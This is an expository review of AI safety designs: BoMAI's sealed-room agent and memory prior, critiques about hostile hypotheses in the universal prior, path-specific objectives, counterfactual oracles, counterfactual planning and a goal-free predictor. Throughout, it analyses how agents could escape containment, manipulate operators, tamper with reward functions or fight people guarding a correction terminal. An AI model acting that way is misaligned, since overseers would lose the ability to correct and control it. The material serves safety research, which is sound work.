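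A more basic problem is that most of these networks were probably not world-models. At least five of the agents used methods such as Q-learning, which do not predict the next observation. Their networks show how much memory an agent needs to act well, but the assumption is about how much it needs to predict observations.

The comparison between unrelated tasks is also very different from the relevant one, which is between a room and the same room plus part of the world around it. Cohen and colleagues say the next step should be to test whether an environment takes more memory to model than one it strictly contains. They had found no existing data on this. They present their own comparison as a proof of concept, meant mainly to show that the assumption can be tested, and do not claim to have settled whether it holds.

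Even the better test could provide only limited evidence, because the assumption covers every possible program and trained networks are a tiny sample of programs that people happened to find. A single compact program that predicted accurately and modelled outside events would make the assumption false, so a mathematical argument would be more useful than further experiments. Cohen and colleagues also suggest looking for more basic assumptions that imply this one.

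### From a time penalty to a memory penalty

Cohen's 2019 forum draft penalised computing time instead of memory, and its safety argument was more complicated. A time penalty alone does little to separate the two models of reward, because the operator model must also simulate the outside world eventually, to predict the next episode. The memory model only runs that simulation earlier.

To make the early work wasteful, the draft added an "amnesia antechamber" to the room, where a random event determined whether the operator forgot the episode on the way out. The memory model had to simulate the operator's later actions before the outcome was known, so it would spend time on a future that didn't happen. The operator model could wait for the outcome and simulate only the actual future. The argument needed the assumption that simulating the wrong future is never perfectly useful for predicting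 the right one, which Cohen later called the Useless Computation Assumption.

Commenters doubted this assumption. One said that simulating what the operator would do after leaving might help the model understand the operator's mind, and so predict the scores. Another, David Krueger, noted that operators think about the future when they decide what to type, so a model that simulated those thoughts could reuse the results to simulate the future. Cohen replied that the extra simulation only had to be slightly less than perfectly useful, and that no operator would imagine everything relevant to later episodes. He would have liked to prove the assumption from a simpler principle but couldn't find a way to formalise it.

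This objection still partly applies to the memory penalty. A machine can erase and reuse memory cells, but it can't reuse time. If predicting the operator already takes a lot of temporary working space, a rough simulation of outside events might fit into the same cells without needing more memory. The Space Requirements Assumption amounts to assuming that an accurate enough simulation would not fit.

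Paul Christiano found a different flaw in the draft's prior: it penalised the time a model took to run, but not the time taken to generate the model's description. He supposed that accurately simulating an episode took at least 10¹⁵ steps. With β below 0.999, the penalty would then reduce the true model's weight by a factor of at least e raised to the power 10¹². A rival model could avoid almost all of this penalty, with only a slightly longer description, by calculating the predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and storing them in a lookup table. By Christiano's estimate, the time penalty would have no effect until N exceeded the number of episodes anyone could ever run. The theorem still held, because it concerned only the limit, but the agent's behaviour at any realistic time could have been very strange.

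In May 2019, Cohen revised the prior to depend on the number of states in the Turing machine's table of rules instead of the length of the machine's description. The revision also strengthened the Useless Computation Assumption, because the weaker form made it hard to choose β. Another assumption, which a commenter had named "No Grue", was roughly that the prior does not favor contrived hypotheses. The name comes from a philosophical puzzle about objects that look green until a certain date and blue afterwards.

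The version published at the AAAI conference in 2020 replaced the prior again, this time with one based on the memory penalty. This removed the need for the antechamber and for the Useless Computation and No Grue assumptions. The draft had relied on four assumptions, and the new paper stated two, one about the prior's support and one about space. The argument became easier to examine, but doubt about it now centred on a single claim about memory.

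### What the 2021 version changed

The 2020 prior left a gap. It measured a model's memory by the length of the short tape, but a Turing machine can also store information in its internal state, the line of its rule table that it is currently following. A machine with enough states could keep track of outside events without using any extra cells. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues closed this gap by redefining the space that a model uses as

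Space = ℓ + log₂ S,

where S is the machine's number of states. Doubling the number of states now costs as much as adding one cell. With β = 0.5, a machine with 1,024 times as many states as its rival is at least 1,024 times less likely, just as if it had used ten extra cells.

The 2021 paper also specifies the machine-dependent factor that the earlier one had left open. If N is the number of machines with S states, the prior weight of each model is proportional to

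β^Space / (S² × N).

Dividing by N shares the weight equally among all machines with the same number of states. Cohen and colleagues prove that this prior has finite entropy, which the theorems about exploration and performance require. In the earlier paper, they had only made this a condition on the designer's choice of prior.

The safety argument barely changed. Lemma 1 became Lemma 4, with the same proof, and the definitions of features and benign models now come before the definition of accuracy. The Gym comparison moved from an appendix into the main text, but it used the same ten tasks, so it added no evidence for the central assumption.

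Two new variants of BoMAI are designed to produce correct answers rather than merely convincing ones. In one, two agents debate in the same sealed room, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. Without the sealed room, either agent would gain from seizing enough power to settle the debate in its own favor.

The other variant develops Cohen's earlier idea of judging answers by whether they help the operator make predictions. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and types a probability p that it will happen. The agent maximises its expected score, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. This gives the agent less incentive to tell the operator that nothing ever works. Suppose 5% of candidate drugs work. If the operator always typed 0.05, the agent's average score would be about −0.20 (using natural logarithms).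 If the operator had learned to type 0.9 for drugs that work and 0.01 for the rest, it would be about −0.015.

This agent predicts which events will happen by extrapolating a log of past results. As in Cohen's earlier idea, in its model its own actions have no influence on the results. But its actions have to affect the probability the operator types, or its answers would be useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the sealed room, noting that without it the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

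## Which simplifying assumptions are acceptable

Cohen and colleagues prove their theorems about an agent with unlimited computing power that runs for infinitely many episodes in a sealed room. No real system will match that description. Some of the differences don't matter for safety, but others could make the proofs irrelevant, so a designer needs a way to tell them apart.

### A test for idealisations

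Idealisations that make the agent more capable than it really is are usually conservative. Suppose a proof shows that an assistant able to search every possible plan would gain nothing from tampering. The same is true of an assistant that can search only a thousand plans, because the proof already covers them. Assumptions that restrict what the agent can know, reach or hypothesise have the opposite effect, so the designer has to justify them with evidence. For example, a proof that assumes no printed text can alter the scores file doesn't apply to an assistant that finds such a text.

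The test fails when the agent's safety depends partly on its ability. BoMAI has no reason to act outside its room because it correctly believes that its reward stops when the door opens. An agent with too little computing power to model the operator might plan with a cruder model, which wrongly predicts that acting outside the room would increase its reward.

A safety result can also fail when designers replace an ideal component with a practical one, such as by sampling plans instead of comparing them all. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen thought the most likely way for such a shortcut to break the safety result was by letting in "optimization daemons", parts of a system that pursue goals of their own. Although weaker overall, the practical system could contain a danger that the ideal one lacked.

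A designer should therefore check that no step of the safety argument depends on the agent's extra ability before treating the assumption as conservative. This test applies only to the agent, because assuming a more capable operator, such as one who always spots a false answer, makes a design look safer than it is.

### A prior that includes the truth

BoMAI's theorems require realisability, meaning that its prior must give some weight to the true environment. The safety proof needs the agent to have a set of hypotheses large enough to include the truth, even though assuming this looks generous to the agent. Without this condition, nothing guarantees that the leading model becomes accurate, or that models using more memory than the true one eventually drop out.

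A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false can still become almost certain of one of them. Suppose an operator gives each answer a score of 1 with probability 1/3, but the assistant considers only two models, in which that probability is 1/2 or 1/10. After 100 scores, the evidence will typically favor the first model by about two million to one. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal that both models are wrong. If BoMAI's hypotheses did not include the operator model, BoMAI might come to favor the memory model in the same way.

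Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has worked on an alternative to Bayesianism called infra-Bayesianism. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) illustrates it with a sequence of bits in which the odd-numbered ones are hard to predict. A Bayesian agent might treat each odd-numbered bit as an independent fair coin toss. It would then assign zero probability to only a third of those bits being ones in the long run, even though this could happen. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep a set of probability distributions for those bits, which may include the true one, without assigning a probability to each distribution.

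Such an agent prefers the action with the best worst-case expected reward over the set. If it knows that one answer has an expected score of 0.3 and believes only that another's is between 0.2 and 0.9, it gives the first answer. Unlike a Bayesian agent, it doesn't need an exact model of every part of the world. But its set can still leave out the truth, and a wider set makes the agent more cautious.

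### Unlimited computation in a computable world

The assumption of unlimited planning is conservative for safety, but it makes the agent's usefulness hard to judge. With two possible actions per step, BoMAI evaluates 2ᵐ action sequences for an episode of m steps. Christiano asked on the forum whether the agent would be smarter than a group of 2ᵐ people. He bet that it wouldn't, because the people could run the same brute-force search but would probably do something cleverer. He also asked why anyone with such a good model of physics wouldn't simulate a person and give them a long time to think, which seemed to him safer and more useful.

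Cohen replied that BoMAI would far surpass human performance while its models were still rough, because people manage with very rough models of one another. This is plausible, but the theorems are about an agent that eventually gets the probabilities right.

Cohen suggested a way to bridge this gap in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He argued that an agent limited to k steps of computation could treat the best approximation to the true probabilities computable in k steps as the truth. The same theorems would then apply, and the agent would become benign much sooner. He labelled the idea "Epistemic status: shady". Its clear weakness is that the operator's scores come from the real world, not from the approximation, so the existing proof that the agent's predictions converge doesn't apply.

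The theorems also assume that some program with access to random bits could simulate the world. Quantum mechanics is compatible with this assumption, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one to any desired accuracy. However, the known general methods take exponentially longer, so under the draft's time penalty the true model might have needed an impractical amount of evidence to rank first. The published version's memory penalty reduces this problem, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one without exponentially more memory.

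BoMAI itself is harder to include in a computable world. To find the most probable model exactly, it would have to determine whether arbitrary programs ever finish their calculations between episodes, which no program can do in general. So no program can simulate everything an exact BoMAI might do. A world-model doesn't need to simulate its own agent, because it reads the agent's actions from a tape. But Cohen and colleagues suggest that many instances of BoMAI could share one human mentor. If the mentor learns from one instance and then advises another, each instance becomes part of the other's environment, and the true environment may no longer be among the hypotheses. Real instances would be computable approximations, but each would still need hypotheses detailed enough to describe systems as complex as itself.

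### An untouched computer in a sealed room

The assumptions about the computer and the room restrict what the agent can reach, so both need evidence. Cohen and colleagues specify a disconnected computer with a formally verified operating system, meaning one whose code has been proved to meet a specification. This protects against many software bugs, but not hardware faults or mistakes in the specification. Over an infinite number of episodes, some fault is practically certain. If one episode in a million corrupts a stored score, the chance that no score has been corrupted after ten million episodes is about 0.00005. A few random errors would probably do little harm, but a proof for a real machine would have to allow for them.

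The case for the room depends on three physical assumptions:

- Information travels only through sound and other matter waves, packets of matter, light, or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a human body and clothes.
- The operator cannot control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

From these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues argue that engineers could keep the information leaving the room during an episode below a chosen number of bits. The glass box's solid support is the hardest part because it carries vibrations. They propose damping the vibrations and masking what remains with random noise.

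A low limit does not seal the room perfectly, since 20 bits are enough to select one of a million prearranged messages. But the agent would gain from a leak only if some effect also returned and raised its reward before the episode ended. An outward leak alone could do harm, but the agent would have no incentive to cause it.

One commenter objected that people can prove something impossible only under a particular model of physics, and a superintelligent agent might understand physics better than they do. Cohen still thought it extremely likely that a person or computer with a limited energy supply could use only the known channels. This judgement is reasonable, but relying on it is riskier with a more capable agent. Another commenter asked whether the room had to work, or whether the agent only had to believe that it did. Such a design would depend on the agent never learning that the room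 didn't work.

BoMAI's formal framework also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so the agent sends out actions and receives observations, but its calculations have no other effects. A real computer draws power and produces heat, sound and radio waves while it calculates, even if it prints nothing. Cohen pointed out that the outer vacuum and the metal cage would block sound and radio signals, and suggested limiting the power supply. BoMAI as specified would not plan to signal through these side effects, because it only chooses what to print. But a practical agent might also learn to choose which calculations to run, and those choices would be actions that BoMAI's causal diagram leaves out.

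### Repeated episodes and causal decision theory

Cohen describes BoMAI as a causal decision theorist, which means that it judges a plan by what its actions would cause. Other decision theories also let an agent consider what its choice implies about agents that reason the same way. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether such reasoning could connect episodes that are meant to be separate. The agent in episode 117 might expect the agents in episodes 116 and 118 to reason as it does, and cooperate with them to raise all their rewards. Or, after a low reward, it might arrange for episode 117 to be repeated many times with higher rewards.

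Suppose the assistant expects 8 points from ten questions of honest work. It could instead persuade the operator to leave after question 3, which gives it 2.4 points, and then to run 99 copies of the episode that each score 10. If the assistant counts only the original run, it has no reason to do this. But if it considers itself equally likely to be in any of the 100 runs, it values the plan at (2.4 + 99 × 10)/100, or about 9.9 points.

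Cohen replied that each episode occupies a single stretch of tape in all of BoMAI's models, so none of them contains a second episode 117. The commenter answered that an agent that cared only about the current run could still want more copies, because they would make it more likely that the current run was one with a high reward. Cohen accepted that a world-model could work this way, with its reward coming from a randomly chosen copy. But the operator would have to leave the room to create the copies, so he considered this world-model similar to the memory model. He also noted that the evidence would rule it out if two copies ever received different observations or rewards.

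Causal decision theory is therefore not enough to remove the incentive, because the agent's prior must also keep such models from becoming the most probable. The choice of decision theory also needs justification, since it makes the agent ignore some possible gains. BoMAI's algorithm specifies causal decision theory, but it can't be assumed in an agent that learned how to make decisions.

### Safe only in the limit

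Christiano argued that the agent can act on false predictions only finitely many times, because a model loses weight when its predictions fail. This number may still be large. Suppose a dangerous model starts with R times the weight of the true one, and each failed prediction divides that ratio by k. The dangerous model then keeps the greater weight for about log R / log k failures. If R is 2¹⁰⁰ and k is 100, the agent can act on the dangerous model 16 times before the true one overtakes it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does is about 56%.

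Christiano said that this kind of safety is easier to achieve than it sounds if one assumes that "nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time". The Eventual Benignity Theorem allows any finite number of dangerous episodes. A catastrophe in episode 3 would not contradict it, because the mathematical model includes episode 4 even if no one is left to run it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that throughout an agent's lifetime "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious", and that it doesn't become so by accident. A commenter had objected to similar wording in the draft, arguing that a hostile model might control the agent before the theorem took effect. Cohen agreed that the wording would be misleading in that case, but he didn't expect that to happen.

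A guarantee for a real system would have to limit either the number of dangerous episodes or the harm each could do. Cohen sketched one approach for the draft's time-penalised prior. Designers would set a minimum amount of computation for world-models, raise it slightly after each episode, and stop when the agent reached human level. Small enough steps should be safe if every dangerous model needed at least some fixed multiple of its harmless counterpart's computation. But nobody knew the multiple, and too large a step could take the agent past the harmless models before anyone noticed.

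### How a lookup table avoids the time penalty

Designers may learn little about a real system from a result about the limit, as Christiano's objection to the draft's prior shows. In his example, a true model needs 10¹⁵ steps per episode and β = 0.999, so the prior reduces the model's weight by a factor of about e^(10¹²). Making its description about 1.4 trillion bits longer would have the same effect.

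A rival model avoids almost all of this penalty by looking up its predictions for the first N episodes in a precomputed table. The table would be enormous, but the draft based its complexity penalty on the length of the shortest program that could produce the machine's description, not on the description's own length or the time needed to produce it. The rival's complexity penalty is therefore only slightly larger than the physics program's, because it adds only a short instruction to build the table and a way of specifying N.

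Large numbers can have short descriptions. Writing "10 to the power 100" takes a few dozen bits, so the rival can cover that many episodes and avoid a penalty of over a trillion bits. The true model wins only once N is so large that specifying it takes about as many bits as the penalty. Christiano estimated that this happens when N exceeds BB(10¹²), where BB is the busy beaver function. It measures how long a program of a given size can run before it stops, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

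If the memory model and the operator model both used lookup tables, they would run at about the same speed, so the time penalty would not separate them in any realistic episode.

The 2021 prior gives very little weight to each machine that stores a large table in its states. Suppose an episode has ten steps, with two possible actions and two possible replies at each. It can unfold in more than a million ways, and a table with a separate state for each needs over a million states. Cohen and colleagues divide the weight for each number of states equally among the machines with that many states. There are at least Sˢ machines with S states, so a machine with a million states gets at most one part in 10^(6,000,000) of the weight for that number. Putting the table on the long work tape instead doesn't help, because the machine cannot move along that tape during an episode.

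### Hypotheses with aims of their own

A larger set of hypotheses makes an agent more capable, but some of those hypotheses may be dangerous. The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, includes every program as a hypothesis and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. Some of these programs will simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who may have aims of their own. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, develops Christiano's argument that such inhabitants could influence anyone who relied on this prior.

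In the argument, a short program simulates a universe with simple laws for long enough that intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants realise that agents in other universes may be using the universal prior to make important decisions. They also work out which part of their universe serves as the program's output. They use it to accurately predict what one of those agents will observe, and the program gains weight as the predictions come true. When the agent faces an important decision, they switch to a false prediction that leads it to act as they want.

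This program could have a larger weight than an honest model of the agent's world. Suppose the laws of our universe take 500 bits to specify, and picking out the agent's observations takes another 300. The inhabitants' universe might take 450 bits, with another 100 to pick out the output they control. Their program doesn't need the 300 bits that locate the agent's observations, because the inhabitants can work out where the important decisions are being made. The hostile program is then 250 bits shorter, so its prior weight is 2²⁵⁰ times larger. These numbers are made up, and different ones could reverse the result, but nobody knows how to calculate the real ones.

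Wei Dai applied a similar argument to the draft of BoMAI in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. If an exact simulation of quantum physics is very slow, the leading model might simulate an alien superintelligence that has found faster ways to predict the operator. At some point the superintelligence would make BoMAI print something that took control of the operator's mind. Cohen answered that the time penalty would favor a program that only runs the aliens' prediction method, because a program that first simulates the aliens must be slower.

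Wei Dai replied that the slower program could still be much shorter. As an analogy, he considered the shortest program that would get a robot from a planet without technology to another star. That program would probably be a general intelligence with a reason to travel, because a list of every invention needed along the way would be much longer.

Christiano illustrated this with approximations to physics. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to state, and a fast approximation good enough to predict people takes a million. An honest program that contains the approximation needs a million bits. A program containing simulated scientists might need little more than 1,000, because the scientists can learn the laws and derive the approximation themselves.

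Cohen thought a program could search for good approximations without having aims of its own, and that it would be shorter than one that did the same science and then turned on its user. Christiano asked for an example of such a search that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on both length and speed. They didn't settle the question.

Cohen's other defence was that BoMAI plans only with its most probable model. He thought a group of hostile models with as little as 2% of the total weight might take over an agent that averages over its models. A hostile model can take over BoMAI only if it is itself the most probable one. He still put the chance that hostile models dominated the draft's prior at about 20%, which he considered very high, so he conceded the point.

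The published memory penalty weakens Cohen's argument about speed, because simulated reasoners can now think for as long as they like between episodes.

A hostile model may not need to make any prediction that is later shown to be false. One commenter described a model that predicts scores correctly for the mentor's answers and for the one answer it is steering BoMAI towards, but gives false predictions for the rest.

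| Possible answer | True score | Score the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A useful, harmless answer | 0.90 | 0 |
| An answer that spreads a harmful idea | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The mentor's best answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |

BoMAI gives the harmful answer and receives exactly the score it expected. Neither BoMAI nor the mentor ever tries the harmless answer, so the model never loses posterior weight. Christiano's argument that errors happen only finitely often doesn't apply, because the model is wrong only about things that never happen.

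Cohen replied that the model would not be benign if it chose which answers to promote by their effects outside the room, and the draft's assumptions would then exclude it, but that it would be benign if it chose on any other basis. The published definition seems to leave a gap, however. Suppose the simulated reasoners forecast each answer's effects on the outside world and decide before the episode which answers to mark down. The model's predicted rewards then match a real feature, the typed score with certain answers set to 0. That feature doesn't depend on anything the current episode causes outside the room, so the model counts as benign. The safety theorem would not rule it out if its list of answers were compact enough to fit in the available memory.

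A later forum post, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, challenges the original argument because the universal prior is uncomputable. Reasoners inside a computer program cannot use the prior or simulate anyone else using it, so it is unclear how they could look for universes where somebody does. A commenter replied that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. The reasoners might therefore understand the prior well enough to influence it, even without the power to use it.

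This reply shows that uncomputability alone doesn't refute the argument. But any real agent would use a computable approximation, and the hostile reasoners would have to work out which one. Limits on computation might also exclude programs that simulate the whole history of a civilisation. One participant in the BoMAI discussion thought such limits would probably still allow simpler programs that behave like scientists.

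### What guaranteed safe AI assumes

Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI want to prove that a system meets a specification of acceptable behaviour, according to a world-model that people can examine. A verifier then checks the proof. BoMAI instead learns its own model, which Cohen and colleagues treat as a black box that may contain nothing people would recognise as a description of the world. A model that people write is less likely to contain hostile reasoners, but someone has to make sure it covers everything relevant to the guarantee.

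The world-model could in principle be very simple. Even the assumption that a system's inputs are independent and always come from the same distribution is a crude world-model, but it doesn't describe how the system's actions change its surroundings. More useful guarantees would require a model of some of the physics of those surroundings, and perhaps of human behavior. Some supporters would prefer to leave people out of the model if possible. That may be feasible for a system that controls a machine, but a proof that an assistant won't manipulate its operator has to assume something about how the operator responds to text.

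The model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers can prove that an aircraft controller is safe in any gust up to 20 metres per second without predicting the next gust. The proof is conservative up to that limit because it includes the worst gust in the range, but it doesn't cover a gust of 25 metres per second.

Cryptographers also prove guarantees without a complete model of the world. They often assume that an attacker cannot solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. This assumption limits the attacker's ability, but for well-studied problems it is supported by decades of failed attempts to solve them. Nobody has comparable evidence of limits on what an advanced AI system could persuade people to do.

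Another safeguard is to monitor the system's surroundings for signs that the model is wrong, and to switch the system to a safe mode, in which people can disable it, if any appear. This can work for the aircraft if the monitor detects the stronger wind before the controller fails. It helps less with an error like BoMAI's memory model, which fits every observation until the agent acts on it.

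## Objectives that leave out a causal route

BoMAI is safe only if its learned world-model predicts no gain from acting outside the room. Some other designs let the model represent a dangerous causal route accurately but leave that route out of the objective. For example, a recommender might predict exactly how heated posts change its users' opinions and how those opinions produce clicks. But when it calculates a feed's value, it excludes any clicks the feed would gain by changing opinions. Learning more about the route therefore doesn't increase the recommender's incentive to use it. However, the designer has to know which route to leave out.

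### Holding a variable at its natural value

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political opinions are an example, since few people would trust a company to decide which opinions its users should have. The program that computes the reward is another, because an altered program may no longer penalise the agent for altering it.

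To build a path-specific objective, the designer picks a baseline action and works out what the delicate variable would do if the agent took it. The agent then evaluates all its options in a modified model, where the variable behaves that way whatever the agent does. Let Z be the delicate variable, a the action under consideration and ā the baseline action. The agent maximises

E[ U(a, Z(ā)) ],

whereas an ordinary agent maximises E[ U(a, Z(a)) ]. In the modified model, no path runs from the decision through Z to the utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. All the action's other effects still count. If the agent acts many times, the designer also has to assume a policy for its later actions, and Z keeps its natural course through all the later steps.

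The earlier recommender example shows how much depends on the baseline. Moderate users click 30 times on the neutral feed and 25 times on the heated one. Partisan users click 20 times on the neutral feed and 50 times on the heated one. The heated feed turns 60% of users partisan.

| Baseline | Opinions the agent assumes | Value of neutral feed | Value of heated feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary agent) | Whatever the chosen feed produces | 30 | 40 |
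| Neutral feed | All moderate | 30 | 25 |
| Heated feed | 60% partisan | 24 | 40 |

With the neutral baseline, the recommender shows the neutral feed. With the heated baseline, it treats polarisation as something that would happen anyway, so it shows the heated feed and causes the polarisation. Neither version has a control incentive on opinion, so checking for one wouldn't reveal that the heated baseline is bad.

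Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the natural course of the variable. Designers can simulate it under a policy they trust, use a rule for how it usually changes, or freeze it at its current value, as when a recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

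### The experiments

In a small test case, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues made the person's position the delicate variable and froze it at its current value. In the modified model, the short way stays blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long way and gets a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the position is frozen at "in the river" and the agent takes the short way. The researchers also tested an agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the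 cleared path, earning an average reward of 1.43.

A penalty for pushing people would have worked just as well in this example, which only illustrates the mechanism. The mechanism is meant for variables where nobody can write the right penalty.

A second experiment simulated news readers, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers who got good recommendations visited more often, and all readers became more interested in whatever they were shown. Every ten steps, the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst, which favoured recommenders that made readers more predictable. Scoring the recommenders as if readers' preferences had followed their natural course slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. All three ways of estimating the natural course worked about equally well.

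The drift continued, though. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers came to like anything they saw. An accurate recommender shows people more of the same topics, so it changes their preferences faster even if its objective doesn't reward the change.

### Indifference and protection

An agent that is indifferent to a variable won't make sacrifices to change it or to preserve it. Suppose the short way to the ice cream is open but so narrow that running along it knocks the person into the river, and that it earns 1.01 while the long way earns 1. The path-specific agent would never push the person to get 10, but it takes the short way and injures them for an extra 0.01, because it gives no weight to the fall.

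A protective agent would give up some reward to keep the person dry. To build one, designers would have to specify how much the person's position matters, and path-specific objectives are meant to avoid such specifications. The method therefore also needs what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that side effects on the variable are unlikely to be bad. They compare this to a website that makes users type a phrase before deleting their files, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete them.

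A reward program in a separate part of the computer may well be stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions might be too, since people already face pressure from many directions. That assumption seems less safe for an agent that talks to millions of people every day. If each decision takes users' current opinions as its baseline, small side effects accumulate. An agent that turns 1% of the remaining moderates partisan each day will have converted 63% of them after 100 days, without ever having an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the content a user finds most interesting may happen to be the content that radicalises them. They consider stability hard to prove and a matter of degree.

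The designer must also get the causal graph right. If heated posts make users angry as well as partisan, and angry users click more, holding only opinion fixed still leaves the agent with a reason to make users angry. An error in the estimated natural course of opinion matters less for the agent's incentives. The agent may choose the wrong feed, but it still gains nothing by changing opinions, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on its choice of feed.

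Experiments on real users generally can't measure the objective over several steps, because that would require, for example, showing a person a week of heated posts while their opinions developed as if the posts had been neutral. A simulator can do this, so the designer needs either a good simulator or further assumptions about how people respond.

### Answers scored only when nobody reads them

In Armstrong's coin-toss scheme for forecasts, a machine scores only the answers that nobody reads, which leaves out the causal route from an answer through its readers to the reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this design a counterfactual oracle and the unread cases erasures. The oracle shuts down before anyone reads its other answers.

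*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy has an arrow to the reward.

Let F be the quantity the oracle forecasts, o its answer, and E the event that the answer is erased. With a suitable scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², the best answer is E[F | E], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

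Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle on 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If people read it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a fixed profit of 6 would make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The trained oracle's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on the ones people read. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on forecasts people read would forecast 10.5, because the company would then make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate on those forecasts, but it has no incentive to make its forecasts come true.

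The design relies on the erased answer staying hidden and on a scoring system that the oracle can't influence. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8. A manipulative one scores 0.79 if it stays hidden, but 1 if it leaks, because the person who reads it then acts in a way that raises the score. The manipulative answer has the higher expected score if the oracle assigns a probability of more than about 5% to an erased answer leaking.

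Users could also undo the design by taking the reasonable precaution of asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle would then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Suppose two oracles serve as each other's backup, and erasures are so rare that both answers are almost never erased together. For the company above, each oracle's best answer is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's, which holds for both only if each answers 10.5. The two oracles therefore give the self-fulfilling forecast, even though neither gains anything from the effect of its own answer.

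The oracle also does nothing to protect people from the effects of its answers. In the experiment, a forecast of 6 raised the company's profit by 1.8 as a side effect. An honest forecast of bankruptcy could likewise start a panic, and the oracle would have no incentive to withhold it or phrase it carefully.

### Planning in an altered world-model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates the world an agent learns about from the one it plans in. The agent learns as accurate a model as it can. The designer's code then copies this model, changes the copy in a specific way, finds the best action in the changed copy and takes that action in the real world.

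In Holtman's main example, people use an input terminal to correct the agent's reward function while it runs. Suppose the current function counts paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. An agent that plans with an unaltered model installs the new function, and would fight the people guarding the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning. In the altered copy of the model, the current reward function applies to every future step, whatever anyone enters later. Installing the new function would then add no reward, and would take time the agent could use to make 10 paperclips. When people do change the function, the agent uses the new one the next time it plans.

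Holtman argues that only the planner inside the altered world maximises the reward, and the real agent just carries out the planner's choice. This is a convincing answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would eventually notice how much it was missing, if the planner is a separate piece of code. A neural network trained to act well may instead plan somewhere inside itself, and then the designer has no obvious copy of the world to alter.

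Where the separation exists, the agent doesn't have to be ignorant, because it can still use the accurate model for everything else. This avoids the difficulty with safeguards that require permanently mistaken beliefs. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, suggests that regulators could require powerful commercial AI systems to use a "specifically incorrect world model".

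The designer has to alter every causal route that matters. Holtman's agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could still dismantle the terminal and make paperclips from the metal. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap metal nearby. The agent then has less to gain from dismantling the terminal, but still no reason to look after it. It also has no reason to keep its options open for a future change of goal. For example, it might use the last of the steel for paperclips the evening before people ask it to make staples instead.

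Changing one part of the model can also have unexpected effects on other parts. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, the people in the altered world attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work, and the real agent bases its actions on that imaginary conflict. An agent might also build a second agent to help with its current goal, without copying the safety mechanisms. Holtman applies the same method to an off switch, and says that stopping such helper agents in an emergency remains an unsolved problem.

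He also describes a counterfactual oracle that needs no real erasures, because it plans as if its screen were always blank. But the oracle then has to predict how people react to a blank screen without data on such reactions, which Armstrong's occasional erasures provide.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would predict events without pursuing goals. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it in their own work, to check AI agents' actions, or to help design more advanced AI safely. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system).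 They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument for the predictor. The predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, given a fixed set of data. Most text enters the data as a record that somebody made a claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to let it explain what people write, including their goals and lies, without learning to imitate them.

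This objective leaves out the causal route from the predictor's published answers, through their effects on the world, back to its training. Developers must not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. They also must not choose between versions based on their accuracy after release, because that would favor a version that made self-fulfilling forecasts. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers.

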